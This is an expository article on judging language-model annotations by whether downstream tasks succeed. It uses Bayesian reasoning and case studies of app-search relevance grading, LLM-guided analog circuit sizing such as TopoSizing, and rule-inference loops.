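# Checking language-model annotations by whether later tasks succeed

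## What a later success can say about an annotation

Downstream validation is the practice of judging a label by what happens when someone uses it. Here the labels are annotations, which are statements that a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, writes about something it has read, such as a document, a circuit or a proof. An annotation might be that a transistor belongs to an amplifier's input pair, that a web page deserves four out of five for quality, or that a condition holds every time a program repeats a step. The step that uses the annotation is the downstream task, and it has a measurable result, such as a working circuit, a finished proof or a better-trained model. A correct annotation is only one of many possible causes of a good result, though people often conclude from a good result that the annotation was right.

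### An everyday case: app search

A ranking program orders the search results in Apple's App Store. Apple trains it partly on what people click and download, which the search logs record in abundance. It also trains it on textual relevance, meaning how well an app fits the words of a query, which human judges have to grade for each pair of query and app. *Scaling Search Relevance* (Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apple dealt with a shortage of these human grades. Apple trained a fairly small language model on the grades it had, used the model to grade millions more pairs, and added the new grades to the ranker's training data. Each grade is an annotation, and ranking is the downstream task.

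They then compared the model's grades with those of human judges on pairs the model had not seen. The model scored 0.80 on F1, a measure of agreement where 1 means every grade matches, while a model ten times larger without the special training scored 0.38. After that, they ran the old and new rankers side by side on live traffic around the world. The share of search sessions with at least one download was 0.24% higher with the new ranker, and the gain was largest on rare queries, where there are few clicks to learn from.

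Only the F1 score needed reference labels, which come from a trusted source, usually human experts, and are expensive. *Metric Match* (2026), a study of how to pick the model outputs that humans should check, puts the price of an expert oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) spent $416 on crowdworkers' labels for 5,000 German TikTok comments, while GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, labelled almost 26,000 comments for $28. They also cite a survey in which 94% of practitioners called annotation a limiting factor. The saving depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates at most a quarter of a cent per example for a model on one's own hardware, but about 36 cents for a top commercial one, close to the price of crowd labels. Apple counts downloads anyway, and most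 of the appeal of downstream validation is that such evidence is available whether or not anyone pays for it.

### Three claims that one success may seem to support

The extra downloads could be evidence that the grades are true, that they are useful for ranking, or that the search system as a whole works. The live test does not support these three claims equally.

It supports the last one directly, at least for the traffic of that period. It also gives good support for usefulness, because the comparison was with the old ranker, which was trained without the model's grades. It gives much less support for truth. Neither group of users got a ranker trained on wrong grades, so the test could not show how wrong grades would have affected downloads. The test also gave a single result for millions of grades. With an F1 of 0.80, many of those grades presumably differ from what a human judge would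 have written, and downloads still rose.

The grades describe textual fit, but in the offline figures, adding them did more to improve predictions of what people click and download. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, textual relevance for the top result rose from 0.867 to 0.868, while behavioural relevance rose from 0.646 to 0.652. That is fine for Apple's purposes, but it means that a label can help for reasons other than being true. Confidence in the accuracy of these grades therefore rests mainly on the comparison with human judges.

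A correct annotation can also fail to improve the later task. Spärck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, questioned the assumption that better performance on a subtask gives better performance on the whole task. Her example was search through recorded speech. Once the transcripts are fairly good, the search method affects the results far more than the remaining transcription errors do, so a more accurate transcript may hardly improve them.

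### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Researchers in language processing had names for this problem long before models wrote labels. In their Cambridge technical report *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993) concluded that evaluation needed to take proper account of a system's tasks and settings. Their later book of the same title separates intrinsic criteria, which concern a system's own objective, from extrinsic criteria, which concern its function within the larger setup of people and machines. *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a summary of a talk by Spärck Jones, quotes the book's example of a translation program, for which the quality of the translation is an intrinsic criterion and how easily human editors can tidy up the output is an extrinsic one.

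The same program can be tested in both ways. In *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994), Spärck Jones gave the example of a program that sorts texts into categories. An evaluator can compare its categories with ones that people assigned independently, or look at how much of the output its recipients throw away. She also warned about judging a part by the whole, using an imagined system called PlanS that teaches house design to architecture students, who draw plans and type questions in ordinary English. Testing whether the students learn faster gives a first view of the whole arrangement, but it doesn't show specifically what the English interface contributes. To find that out, Spärck Jones proposed building a rival interface out of menus, training substitute students and comparing the plans they produced, though she admitted that this would be elaborate and costly.

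The two kinds of evaluation can also disagree, and Belz (2009) collected cases in *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?*. Doctors rated graphs of medical data above written descriptions of the same data, yet did better at diagnosis with the text. Across 15 systems that generate language, eight intrinsic measures agreed well with one another but had either no significant correlation or a negative one with three measures of how people performed a task. Belz also objected to treating human ratings as final, because researchers then discard any automatic score that contradicts the ratings, and no result can count against them. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, still listed the design of intrinsic tests that track extrinsic ones as an open problem.

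*Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems* held that a general-purpose system can be evaluated meaningfully only for a specific task. Walter disagreed in a 1998 review, arguing that the book's own method could reveal a good deal about such a system's limits without a specific task.

Belz reported that people skipped extrinsic evaluation because it took too much time and money. That has changed where a company already runs live tests or an engineer already runs a simulator, since an extrinsic result now takes less time and money to get than an intrinsic one. People also use the results differently. Spärck Jones and Belz wanted extrinsic tests to find out whether a system was useful. In downstream validation, people use the same kind of test to conclude that a label is true, which is an intrinsic property. That extra step needs a separate argument based on probability.

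### How much one success should change one's mind

Write P(right) for the probability that an annotation is right before anyone runs the downstream task, and P(right | success) for the probability once the task has succeeded. The standard rule for updating on evidence, Bayes' rule, gives

P(right | success) = P(success | right) × P(right) / P(success)

where P(success) adds up the successes from right annotations and from wrong ones:

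P(success) = P(success | right) × P(right) + P(success | wrong) × P(wrong)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 annotations, of which 700 are right, so P(right) is 0.70, and right annotations lead to success 95% of the time. How much a success tells us about an annotation then depends on how often wrong annotations also lead to success. Suppose they do so 80% of the time under a lenient check and 10% of the time under a strict one.

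| | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Right annotations that pass (of 700) | 665 | 665 |
| Wrong annotations that pass (of 300) | 240 | 30 |
| All annotations that pass | 905 | 695 |
| Probability of being right after a pass | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Probability of being right after a failure | 0.37 | 0.11 |

A pass on the lenient check raises the probability that an annotation is correct only from 0.70 to 0.73. Yet a team using the check would see nine successes in every ten runs and might well feel reassured. A failure is more informative, since it lowers the probability to 0.37.

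A false acceptance is a wrong annotation that passes, and a false rejection is a right annotation that fails. The lenient check produces 240 false acceptances, and each check produces 35 false rejections. The lenient check is therefore wrong 275 times in 1,000, but the kind of mistake matters as well as the overall error rate. A check with 35 false acceptances and 240 false rejections would be wrong just as often, but 93% of the annotations it passed would be right. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models checking their own answers to questions about medical images, makes the same point about overall error rates. It found that the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

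Discrimination is how much more often right annotations pass than wrong ones. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether model reviewers notice that an answer relies on a clause no longer in force. It measures discrimination by subtracting the rate of false alarms on correct answers from the rate of caught faults. On that measure, the lenient check scores 0.15 and the strict one 0.85. A reviewer that flags every answer scores zero, because its false alarm rate is as high as its rate of caught faults.

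*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) instead uses the ratio P(success | right) / P(success | wrong), which is the number the updating rule multiplies the odds by after a success. A starting probability of 0.70 gives odds of 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.3 to 1. The lenient check's ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so a success raises the odds to about 2.8 to 1. The strict check's ratio is 9.5, so a success raises them to about 22 to 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, a success doesn't change the odds. A check can have a high ratio but a small difference between the two probabilities. For example, a check that passes 2% of right annotations and 0.1% of wrong ones has a ratio of 20 and a difference of under 0.02. Its successes are strong evidence, but it rejects 98% of right annotations.

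The evidence from independent checks multiplies, and about thirteen successes on independent lenient checks would match one success on the strict check. Running the same downstream task again on the same annotation is unlikely to provide an independent check, because whatever let a wrong annotation through the first time will probably let it through again.

The downstream score does not provide any of these inputs. P(right) can be estimated by comparing a sample of annotations with reference labels. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025), for instance, found that model grades matched human grades exactly 73.7% of the time. Estimating the pass rate of wrong annotations takes more work, because someone has to run the task with annotations they know are wrong and record how often it succeeds.

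### Where the check sits

Many systems do not stop at one attempt. The model proposes an annotation, something checks it, and the model revises. Wei, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *TopoSizing*, call this a hypothesis-verification-refinement loop, in a system that labels the parts of a circuit before choosing transistor sizes. In general form it looks like this:

```
object to annotate
      |
      v
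HYPOTHESIS: model proposes an annotation <----+
      |                                       |
      v                                       |
VERIFICATION: check inside the loop           |
      |            |                          |
     pass         fail --> REFINEMENT: model revises
      |
      v
downstream task uses the annotation
      |
      v
check after the loop: the measured result
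```

A check inside the loop, such as TopoSizing's consistency checklist, decides whether the model tries again. A check after the loop measures what the finished annotation achieves. If the designer sends the downstream result back to the model for another revision, that result becomes an inside check too. Every annotation that leaves the loop by the "pass" route has passed the inside check, so reporting that these annotations pass it only describes how the loop stops.

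The simplest loop generates new attempts until one passes the check. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, show that with unlimited attempts the share of correct results approaches the check's precision, which is P(right | success). They call the improvement over the model's starting accuracy "verifier gain", which is about 0.03 for the lenient check above and about 0.26 for the strict one. In trials on 144 pairings of a solving model with a checking model, the predicted gain tracked the real one more closely at ten attempts than at three. Across their wider set of 37 models, the gain was smallest when a model checked its own solutions and largest when the checker came from a different model family.

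Their result assumes that the model has some chance of getting the answer right. If it has none, repeated attempts only add chances to accept a wrong answer. Even under the strict check, ten independent wrong attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one false acceptance. A designer can limit this risk by capping the number of attempts and leaving the object unlabelled if none is accepted.

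### Three views of downstream success

One view is that success in a later task is good evidence that an annotation is right. Wei and colleagues take this view of their circuit labels. A second view is that people must compare annotations with a trusted reference, whatever the later result. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) recommends validating model labels case by case, and Hakimi and colleagues keep humans as evaluators even where models write the training labels. A third view is that a success counts as evidence only if a wrong annotation would have made the task fail.

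## The case for success in use: circuit labels that speed up transistor sizing

TopoSizing is the best case for the first view. It labels the parts of analog circuits, which work with continuously varying voltages, and then uses the labels to choose transistor sizes. Wei and colleagues write that "the correctness of sizing outcomes in turn substantiates the reliability" of the labelling. Circuits suit this argument well because the result comes from a physics simulator, so a persuasive explanation from the model can't change it. The labels also affect the search in a few definite ways, and an engineer can run the same search without them.

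### Netlists and sizing

A circuit reaches TopoSizing as a netlist, a text file that lists each device and the wires it connects to. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ADO-LLM*, print a short one, which includes this line:

`xn1 n1 v1 n2 0 nfet l=l1 w=w1`

The line describes an nfet transistor named xn1, whose terminals connect to wires n1, v1, n2 and 0, with length l1 and width w1. The next line describes a transistor xn2 with the same length and width. When Yin and colleagues gave the netlist to ChatGPT, it identified the two as a differential pair, which amplifies the difference between two input voltages. It identified two others as a current mirror, which copies a current from one branch of the circuit to another. These roles are the annotations, and the netlist doesn't state them, although the shared names l1 and w1 are a strong hint here. Wei and colleagues wanted to handle netlists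 without such hints, such as those that software extracts from a picture of a circuit.

Sizing means choosing the widths, lengths and other values for a fixed circuit so that its simulated performance meets a specification. TopoSizing's simplest test is a two-stage amplifier with 11 values to choose. The amplifier must reach a gain of 40 dB and a gain-bandwidth product of 50 MHz, have a phase margin (a measure of stability) of at least 60 degrees, and use no more than 0.5 mW. The largest test, a voltage regulator, has 27 values and about 10^69 possible designs.

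TopoSizing gives each design a score. For each requirement it calculates

r = ± (F − C) / max(|F|, |C|)

where F is the simulated value and C the required one. The sign is plus if higher is better and minus if lower is better. The negative values of r add up to the score, and positive values count as zero. A gain of 30 dB, for instance, costs 0.25, and a power of 1 mW costs 0.5. A design that meets the whole specification scores 0. The roles of the transistors don't appear in the formula, so a good design gets the same score whether the labels that led to it were right or wrong.

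### Bayesian optimisation

Each simulation takes time, so the program has to choose carefully which designs to simulate. Bayesian optimisation is a standard method for this, and Yin and colleagues explain how it works for circuits. The program simulates a few random designs and fits a statistical model, typically a Gaussian process, to the results. The model predicts the score of any untried design and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition function combines the two into a single measure of how worthwhile it would be to simulate the design, which is high when the predicted score is good or the uncertainty is large. The program simulates the design with the highest value, refits the model and repeats.

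When there are many values to choose, large parts of the space stay uncertain, and the program uses too many trials exploring them. To address this, Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization*, proposed TuRBO, which searches inside a trust region, a box around the best design so far. The box doubles in size after several improvements in a row and halves after several failures. If it shrinks below a minimum size, TuRBO drops it and starts a new one. TuRBO works without any information about what the values mean. It beat the alternatives on most of the problems they tried, including planning a rover's route with 60 values to choose. Wei and colleagues built TopoSizing on TuRBO and used plain TuRBO as the comparison without labels.

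### From netlist to labels

TopoSizing first organises the netlist, using ordinary graph algorithms and no language model:

1. It turns the netlist into a graph. Devices and wires are both nodes, and each link between them records the terminal involved, such as a transistor's gate, source or drain.
2. It looks for known sub-circuits, such as differential pairs and current mirrors, by comparing the graph with a library of templates. It replaces each match with a single node that carries the sub-circuit's name.
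3. It groups devices into stages. To do this it removes links that carry no steady current, such as those to capacitors, traces every path from the power supply to ground, and merges paths that meet on the way.

Some of the labels therefore come from exact pattern matching. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then receives a description of this structure in words, proposes what each device and module does, and rates its own confidence. It also works through a checklist of whether every device has a role, whether the roles within a stage fit the way the devices connect, and whether the roles fit the whole circuit. Where its confidence is low, it writes targeted questions, and the answers go into the next revision. The cycle ends when the model's confidence passes a preset threshold.

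The loop therefore checks the labels using the checklist and the model's confidence. Wrong labels can still be consistent, and the model can be confident in them. As the previous section mentioned, Lu and colleagues found that checking helps least when a model checks its own solutions.

Sizing comes after the labelling. If the search stalls, GPT-4o sees the simulation results, but only to advise on where to search next. Wei and colleagues describe no step in which the labels are revised after poor sizing. Bujana and Karsilayan (2026), in *A Self-Calibrating Framework for Analog Circuit Sizing Using LLM-Derived Analytical Equations*, do return the simulator's measurements to the model so that it can revise its equations for the circuit. TopoSizing's arrangement helps the argument from success because nobody kept or discarded labels according to how well the sizing went, so a good sizing result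 isn't just a product of that selection.

### How the labels affect the search

The labels make the problem smaller before the search begins. The two transistors in a differential pair should match, so TopoSizing gives them one shared width and one shared length. Engineers commonly do the same when they size circuits by hand.

The labels influence which designs TopoSizing tries first. GPT-4o might set a rule, for example, that the transistors in a differential pair be more than five times as wide as they are long. TopoSizing draws most of its first designs from the region that satisfies such rules and a fixed share from outside it. Wei and colleagues kept the rules loose to avoid excluding designs that might work.

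The labels are used again when the search stalls, meaning the best score hasn't improved for a set number of rounds. GPT-4o then proposes a new centre and size for the trust region, based on the results so far and the labelled circuit.

Wrong labels would do different amounts of damage in these three places. A bad rule for the first designs, or bad advice during a stall, wastes simulations, but later results can correct the search. A wrong tie could be more serious, because it forces two transistors to share a size for the whole run, even if every design that meets the specification gives them different sizes.

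### What the sizing runs found

Wei and colleagues tested four circuits in a commercial 55-nanometre manufacturing process: the two-stage amplifier, a larger folded-cascode amplifier, a comparator and the voltage regulator. They averaged the results over ten runs on each circuit.

Wei and colleagues also compared TopoSizing with two other ways of using a language model. *LEDRO* (Kochar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has the model narrow the range of each value, searches the narrower ranges with TuRBO, and reports the results to the model for another attempt. ADO-LLM, from Yin and colleagues, adds one design from the model to every four from Bayesian optimisation. Wei and colleagues ran both with GPT-4o and TuRBO, so that the methods would differ only in how they used the language model.

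| Average simulations needed | TopoSizing | LEDRO | ADO-LLM | Plain TuRBO | Reinforcement learning | Commercial tool (Cadence Virtuoso) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage amplifier | 18 | 18 | 24 | 25 | 49 | 197 |
| Folded-cascode amplifier | 32 | 59 | 55 | 66 | 86 | 142 |
| Comparator | 18 | 60 | 72 | 107 | 86 | 108 |
| Regulator | 22 | 33 | 35 | 37 | 60 | 400 |

TopoSizing needed 28% fewer simulations than plain TuRBO on the two-stage amplifier, 52% fewer on the folded-cascode amplifier, 83% fewer on the comparator and 41% fewer on the regulator. (Some of the improvement ratios that Wei and colleagues print don't match their own counts.) The time spent on labelling didn't cancel the saving. On the comparator, a run took 273 seconds on average, against 1,907 for plain TuRBO.

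This is good evidence that TopoSizing is useful, and it can also be used to argue that its labels are true. Plain TuRBO is much the same search without the labels. If the labels had been mostly wrong, they would have sent early trials to poor regions, and the search would have been no faster than TuRBO's. TopoSizing was faster on all four circuits, so its labels were probably mostly right.

A manual correction in the comparison weakens this argument. Models that read a raw netlist often tied the wrong values together, so Wei and colleagues completed the ties by hand for the rival methods that used a language model. They had good reason to do this, since it let every method start from an equally valid setup. But it also removed from the comparison the errors most likely to make sizing fail outright.

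A second set of experiments aimed to make one performance figure as good as possible while meeting the other requirements. Wei and colleagues used them to test whether the model had understood how the values affect performance. TopoSizing started from better designs and seldom stalled for long. It matched or beat the alternatives with fewer simulations, except on the two-stage amplifier, where there was little to gain. They also observed that when the model understood the circuit well, narrowing the search region, as LEDRO does, worked better than proposing single designs, as ADO-LLM does. They suggest that narrowing may have amplified the model's errors on the regulator, which it understood less well.

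That would suggest that misunderstanding shows up in the result. But the counts in the table don't follow the same pattern. ADO-LLM was slightly ahead of LEDRO on the folded-cascode amplifier and slightly behind on the regulator.

### Label accuracy and search speed

The argument that the labels are true depends on wrong labels making the search slower. Wei and colleagues provide a way to test this with ablations, which are runs of TopoSizing with parts removed. One version removed the model's repeated revision, and another removed graph extraction, so the model had to work from the raw netlist. On three of the circuits, both changes made the labels less accurate.

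| Average simulations (share of labels right) | Two-stage amplifier | Folded-cascode amplifier | Comparator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TopoSizing | 18 (100%) | 32 (100%) | 18 (100%) | 22 (100%) |
| Without repeated revision | 19 (100%) | 52 (87%) | 69 (89%) | 39 (86%) |
| Without graph extraction | 37 (100%) | 66 (48%) | 107 (58%) | 37 (59%) |
| Plain TuRBO, no labels | 25 | 66 | 107 | 37 |

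For the folded-cascode amplifier and the comparator, the search slowed down as the labels got worse, which fits the argument. The comparator search took 69 simulations instead of 18 when about a tenth of the labels were wrong.

More accurate labels didn't speed up the search on the regulator. It took 39 simulations with 86% of the labels right and 37 with 59% right. Plain TuRBO, which uses no labels, also took 37, so the labels saved no simulations. On the two-stage amplifier, every version had 100% of the labels right, yet removing the graph extraction raised the count from 18 to 37, well above the 25 that plain TuRBO needed. Something other than label accuracy must have slowed the search. The graph also gives GPT-4o a clearer description of the circuit, and without it the model's sizing advice may have been worse even though its labels were right.

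Oddly, on the other three circuits, the averages without graph extraction are identical to plain TuRBO's. Wei and colleagues don't comment on this. Labels that were only about half right may have made no net difference, or the two rows may come from the same runs.

Speed is still some evidence about the labels. The table has six combinations of circuit and version in which every label was right, and five of them beat plain TuRBO. Two of the six with some wrong labels also did, so a faster search is 2.5 times as likely with a fully correct set of labels as with a flawed one. If the probability that a set is fully correct starts at 0.70, a faster search raises it to 0.85 by Bayes' rule. This is a rough estimate from twelve averages on four circuits, and the table doesn't show how much the runs varied. The two flawed sets that beat TuRBO were 87% and 89% right, which suggests that speed is a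 better test for labels that are half wrong than for labels with a few mistakes.

Meeting the specification is much weaker evidence than the faster search, but Wei and colleagues base their claim that the labels are reliable on it. They take the faster search to show that the labels have practical benefits. Their tables give a simulation count for every version and list no failures, even where only about half the labels were right. If circuits meet the specification every time, whether the labels are right or wrong, then meeting it is no evidence about the labels.

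The best evidence for TopoSizing's labels is their measured accuracy. On three circuits, repeated revision raised accuracy from between 86% and 89% to 100%, so the loop apparently works even though it relies on the model's own judgement. Wei and colleagues also report that when GPT-4o had only the raw netlist for the folded-cascode amplifier, it confused parts of a feedback loop with the main signal path and mislabelled the input pair. The full method corrected these mistakes. Measuring accuracy and identifying the mistakes required reference labels. Wei and colleagues don't say where these came from, but the sizing runs couldn't have supplied them.

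### Why wrong labels can still lead to a working circuit

TuRBO can find a working design by itself, as its counts in the tables show. Labels give it a better or worse start, and it then keeps adjusting its search using simulation results. In Kochar and colleagues' example, plain TuRBO did worse than LEDRO within 1,200 steps, but they acknowledged that it might reach a similar design with many more.

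Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HapBO*, work out how far a search can recover from bad advice. Their method turns a verbal belief about where good solutions lie into a function π(x), which ranges from 0 for an unpromising design x to 1 for a promising one. It then multiplies the acquisition function by

M(x) = (1 − α) + α π(x)

where α is the amount of trust in the belief, with a maximum of 0.9. Even if the belief rates a design at 0, M is at least 0.1. The belief can make a design up to ten times less attractive, but it can't rule the design out, and strong enough evidence from the trials will overcome it.

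For a standard acquisition function and noiseless measurements, Giroux and colleagues prove that a wrong belief worsens the usual bound on the remaining error by a factor of at most 1/(1 − αβ). Here β is 1 − π, where π is the belief's rating of the best design, so β measures how badly the belief underrates that design. With α at 0.9, the factor is 10 when π is 0 and 1 when π is 1. The factor doesn't depend on how wrong the belief is about any other design, so even a guarantee of good performance is little evidence that the belief is true in general.

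Their experiments show the same tolerance. In one, they described a function to a language model, turned its answer into a belief, and searched a different function. When the correlation between the two functions was only about 0.1, searches with the belief still did better on average than searches without one, although the advantage was smaller than with an accurate description. In another experiment, which covered 40 tasks in tuning machine-learning programs, they gave the model a description that pointed to the worst known settings. The search started badly but recovered most of the way towards the best results achieved without a belief.

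Older work also found that a search can recover from misleading beliefs. *Bayesian Optimization with a Prior for the Optimum* (2020) centres the belief about each value in the search on the worst of ten million random samples. The search was slower at first, but within 200 rounds it did about as well as a search with no belief. *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, misleading beliefs add a finite amount of exploration and don't change the eventual result.

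TopoSizing has no such guarantee, and a transistor's role is a different kind of statement from a belief about where good designs lie. But its mechanism is similar, since the program also samples outside the region suggested by the labels and keeps learning from the simulator. Recovering from wrong labels helps an engineer who wants a working circuit, but the better a search does this, the weaker the evidence its success provides that the labels were right.

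Ties are the exception, because they apply for the whole run. A working circuit would be stronger evidence that the ties are right if TopoSizing were likely to fail with wrong ones. Wei and colleagues report no runs with deliberately wrong ties, which would be needed to measure how often it fails.

### Tighter limits and harder circuits

Giroux and colleagues warn that a misleading belief can still hurt when there are few trials. Limiting the number of simulations could therefore make success better evidence that the labels are correct. On TopoSizing's comparator, a limit of 40 would probably let most searches with correct labels finish and stop most of those with only 58% of labels correct, which needed 107 simulations on average. But a suitable limit depends on the circuit. On the two-stage amplifier, a limit of 30 would probably stop many of the searches without graph extraction, even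 though all their labels were correct.

Harder circuits could have a similar effect. *AgenticSizing* (Hao, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a language model assigns roles to the parts of a circuit and other instances of the model then size each part. Labels weren't necessary for success on a simpler circuit that produces a reference voltage, since a standard evolutionary search without them succeeded in all five runs, using 936 simulations on average. AgenticSizing succeeded in four of five, with about 23 simulations in each successful run.

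The result was different on a voltage regulator with 55 transistors and 60 values to choose. Three methods without labels, including Bayesian optimisation, did not succeed in any run within six hours, while Hao and colleagues report that AgenticSizing succeeded in three of five. Success here would be stronger evidence for the labels, because search alone wasn't enough. However, the specification allows 700 microwatts of power, and two of the designs marked as successful use 748 and 985, so only one of the five runs meets the limits as printed. AgenticSizing also differs from the other methods in much more than its labels, so their failures don't show how it would have performed with wrong labels.

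*PVTSizing 2.0* (Kong, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes four of TopoSizing's five authors, reports results on another hard sizing task. The amplifier had 42 values to choose and had to work under 45 combinations of manufacturing variation, supply voltage and temperature. The numerical search succeeded in all ten runs without a language model as adviser, and in all ten with each of three models. As in TopoSizing, the difference was in the amount of computation. The search needed an average of 2,964 simulations without an adviser, 2,946 with GPT-5.5, 2,457 with GPT-5.6 Terra and 1,914 with GPT-6 Astra.

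Kong and colleagues also show why an average run time should be reported with a success rate. When they removed one part of their search method, three of the ten runs failed. The average time of the successful runs fell from 1.21 hours to 1.03, but the average across all ten rose to 3.72 hours when each failure was counted as the full ten hours allowed. TopoSizing's tables have no success rates, so a reader has to assume that every run succeeded.

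In PVTSizing 2.0, the advisers work with circuit roles in the style of TopoSizing, but a preparation step before the search checks those roles directly against the circuit diagram, the netlist and the record of which value belongs to which device. With roles that had passed this check, GPT-5.5 reduced the number of simulations by less than 1%, while GPT-6 Astra reduced it by 35%. The saving therefore seems to depend heavily on how well a model uses the labels, and a small saving doesn't mean that the labels are wrong.

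## Loops that revise the annotation after each measurement

TopoSizing's labels were final before sizing began, so a mislabelled transistor stayed mislabelled whatever the sizing result. A loop that sends each result back to the model allows a stronger argument from success. The argument is that even a badly wrong first annotation is acceptable, because the model revises it after each measurement until the result is good.

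### Rules inferred from examples

In some early loops of this kind, a language model solved puzzles by working out a rule from examples. A puzzle might show three lists of numbers and the number chosen from each. "Pick the smallest" could fit the first two lists and fail on the third, while "pick the first" fits all three. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose several rules, converted each to a form a computer could run, and scored them on the examples. They then showed GPT-4 the examples the best rule failed on, and it wrote new rules. The loop stopped when a rule fit every example, or after three rounds.

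*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) gives enough figures to work out how closely success corresponds to a correct rule. It used 100 puzzles from ARC, a collection in which each puzzle has a rule for turning one grid of coloured squares into another. The annotation is the rule, and the downstream task is to apply it to a new example. For each puzzle, GPT-4 wrote 64 candidate rules in plain English, condensed them to eight, and wrote programs to carry those out. Human judges found a correct rule among the 64 candidates for 49 of the puzzles.

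| | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule among the candidates (49 puzzles) | 28 | 21 |
| No correct rule among them (51 puzzles) | 2 | 49 |

A solution was about 15 times as likely when GPT-4 had found a correct rule (57% against 4%), so success was strong evidence that the rule was correct. Failure was weaker evidence that it was wrong, because GPT-4 had found a correct rule for 30% of the unsolved puzzles. The check works well because the program does exactly what the rule describes, and a wrong program seldom gets a whole grid right by luck. Programs that passed all of a puzzle's examples also passed its test, with one exception.

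Task success can be much less closely tied to the accuracy of a model's stated rule if the model can do the task without that rule. *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) compared the accuracy of models' hypotheses with the same models' performance when working directly from examples. For GPT models, correct guesses about word meanings were associated with slightly better translations, but the other tasks did not show this pattern.

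Loops also differ in what they send back. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) describes a program that drafts research hypotheses, grades them, checks their citations, and sends weak ones back for rewriting, but runs no experiments. It sent back 12 of 34 hypotheses, and only one rewrite was good enough to replace the original. The developers left the loop off by default.

Even with real data, a wrong hypothesis may fit by chance. Qiu and colleagues found that on one set of puzzles, proposing five rules per round solved fewer tasks on new examples (85%) than proposing one (95%). They suspect the loop was selecting rules that fitted only the examples it had seen. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) guards against chance fits by dividing the usual threshold for statistical significance by the number of revisions.

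### Sizing equations corrected by a simulator

Bujana and Karsilayan make the fullest case that early errors hardly matter. Their loop sizes analog circuits, as TopoSizing does, but the model writes the design equations itself:

1. The model reads the netlist and states each transistor's role. It also classifies the transistors by whether they must match a partner, copy a current from a reference transistor, or have a size of their own.
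2. It writes a Python function, typically 200 to 300 lines long, that calculates every size from the specification and predicts how the circuit will perform.
3. Software runs the function and simulates the resulting circuit.
4. A calibration program extracts four electrical properties of each transistor from the simulation and lists the predicted performance beside the measured performance.
5. The model receives these figures with a log of earlier rounds, and rewrites the function.

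The loop ends when one simulation meets every target. Bujana and Karsilayan tried it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 12 circuits of 6 to 28 transistors. Each circuit had 12 targets and got five runs, and all 60 runs met every target. Depending on the circuit, runs took an average of 1.2 to 7.4 rounds after the initial attempt.

Many of the first predictions were poor, and the size of the error was an unreliable guide to how long a circuit would take:

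| Circuit | Median error in first bandwidth prediction | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stage amplifier, 32 nm | 2,776% | 2.6 |
| Gain-boosted amplifier, 65 nm | 23% | 7.4 |
| Gain-boosted amplifier, 90 nm | 2% | 1.8 |

Bujana and Karsilayan conclude that convergence depends on feeding back measurements, not on accurate predictions. But these three circuits are extreme cases. Across all 12, the rank correlation between the first bandwidth error and the number of rounds was 0.62 (1 means both put the circuits in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated). That is a fairly strong link, though 12 circuits are too few to estimate it precisely. Bujana and Karsilayan attribute it to circuits with few acceptable designs, which they say tend to produce both large errors and long runs.

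They call an equation numerically correct if its predictions are close to the measured values. It is structurally correct if it identifies the transistors that control a given aspect of performance, gets the direction of their influence right, and captures the trade-offs between targets that depend on the same transistors. They argue that the loop needs only structural correctness.

For example, suppose an equation always overstates bandwidth by a factor of four, and the circuit needs 100 MHz. The first design has a predicted bandwidth of 100 MHz but measures only 25 MHz. If the model then targets a predicted 400 MHz, the next design will measure 100 MHz, so the circuit works even though the equation is as inaccurate as before. If the equation had the direction of influence backwards, the same correction would lower the bandwidth further.

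Because the loop revises the annotation after each measurement, a converged run provides little evidence about whether the model's original numbers were right, and Bujana and Karsilayan don't claim otherwise. It is still unclear whether convergence shows that the structure was right.

### Does convergence show that the structure is right?

Bujana and Karsilayan checked the equations directly. They used a program to compare 2,634 equations from the final rounds of 326 converged runs with the standard forms for each type of circuit. About 85% matched. Nearly all the rest were valid but written in ways the program didn't recognise, according to a review that went through them by type. They found one deficient equation.

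The audit covers only runs that converged. It shows that the right structure is common among those runs, but not how often equations with the wrong structure also converge, which is needed to apply Bayes' rule. It also covers only final equations. The model rewrites its function every round, so a run could have started with a structural mistake and corrected it later.

The audit's standard was also looser than the definition. In the run that Bujana and Karsilayan report in full, two of the 12 predictions, −19 dB for distortion and 0.5 mV for offset, are constants copied from an earlier measurement. The audit counts both as correct, although a constant doesn't identify any transistor or direction of influence. Another prediction, for phase margin, includes a measured correction of 2.8 degrees. Such corrections are normal engineering practice, but they can make an equation look accurate near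 the last design regardless of its structure.

The one deficient equation was a bandwidth prediction that reduced algebraically to the target itself, so it would have predicted success for any design. The run converged anyway because the model had used a proper equation to choose the sizes. Bujana and Karsilayan add that if the circuit had fallen short, the next measurement would have exposed the problem. But an empty prediction can go uncorrected as long as the circuit works. The instructions even allow for this by telling the model to trust the measurement and leave the sizes alone if the predicted phase margin is disastrous but the measured one passes.

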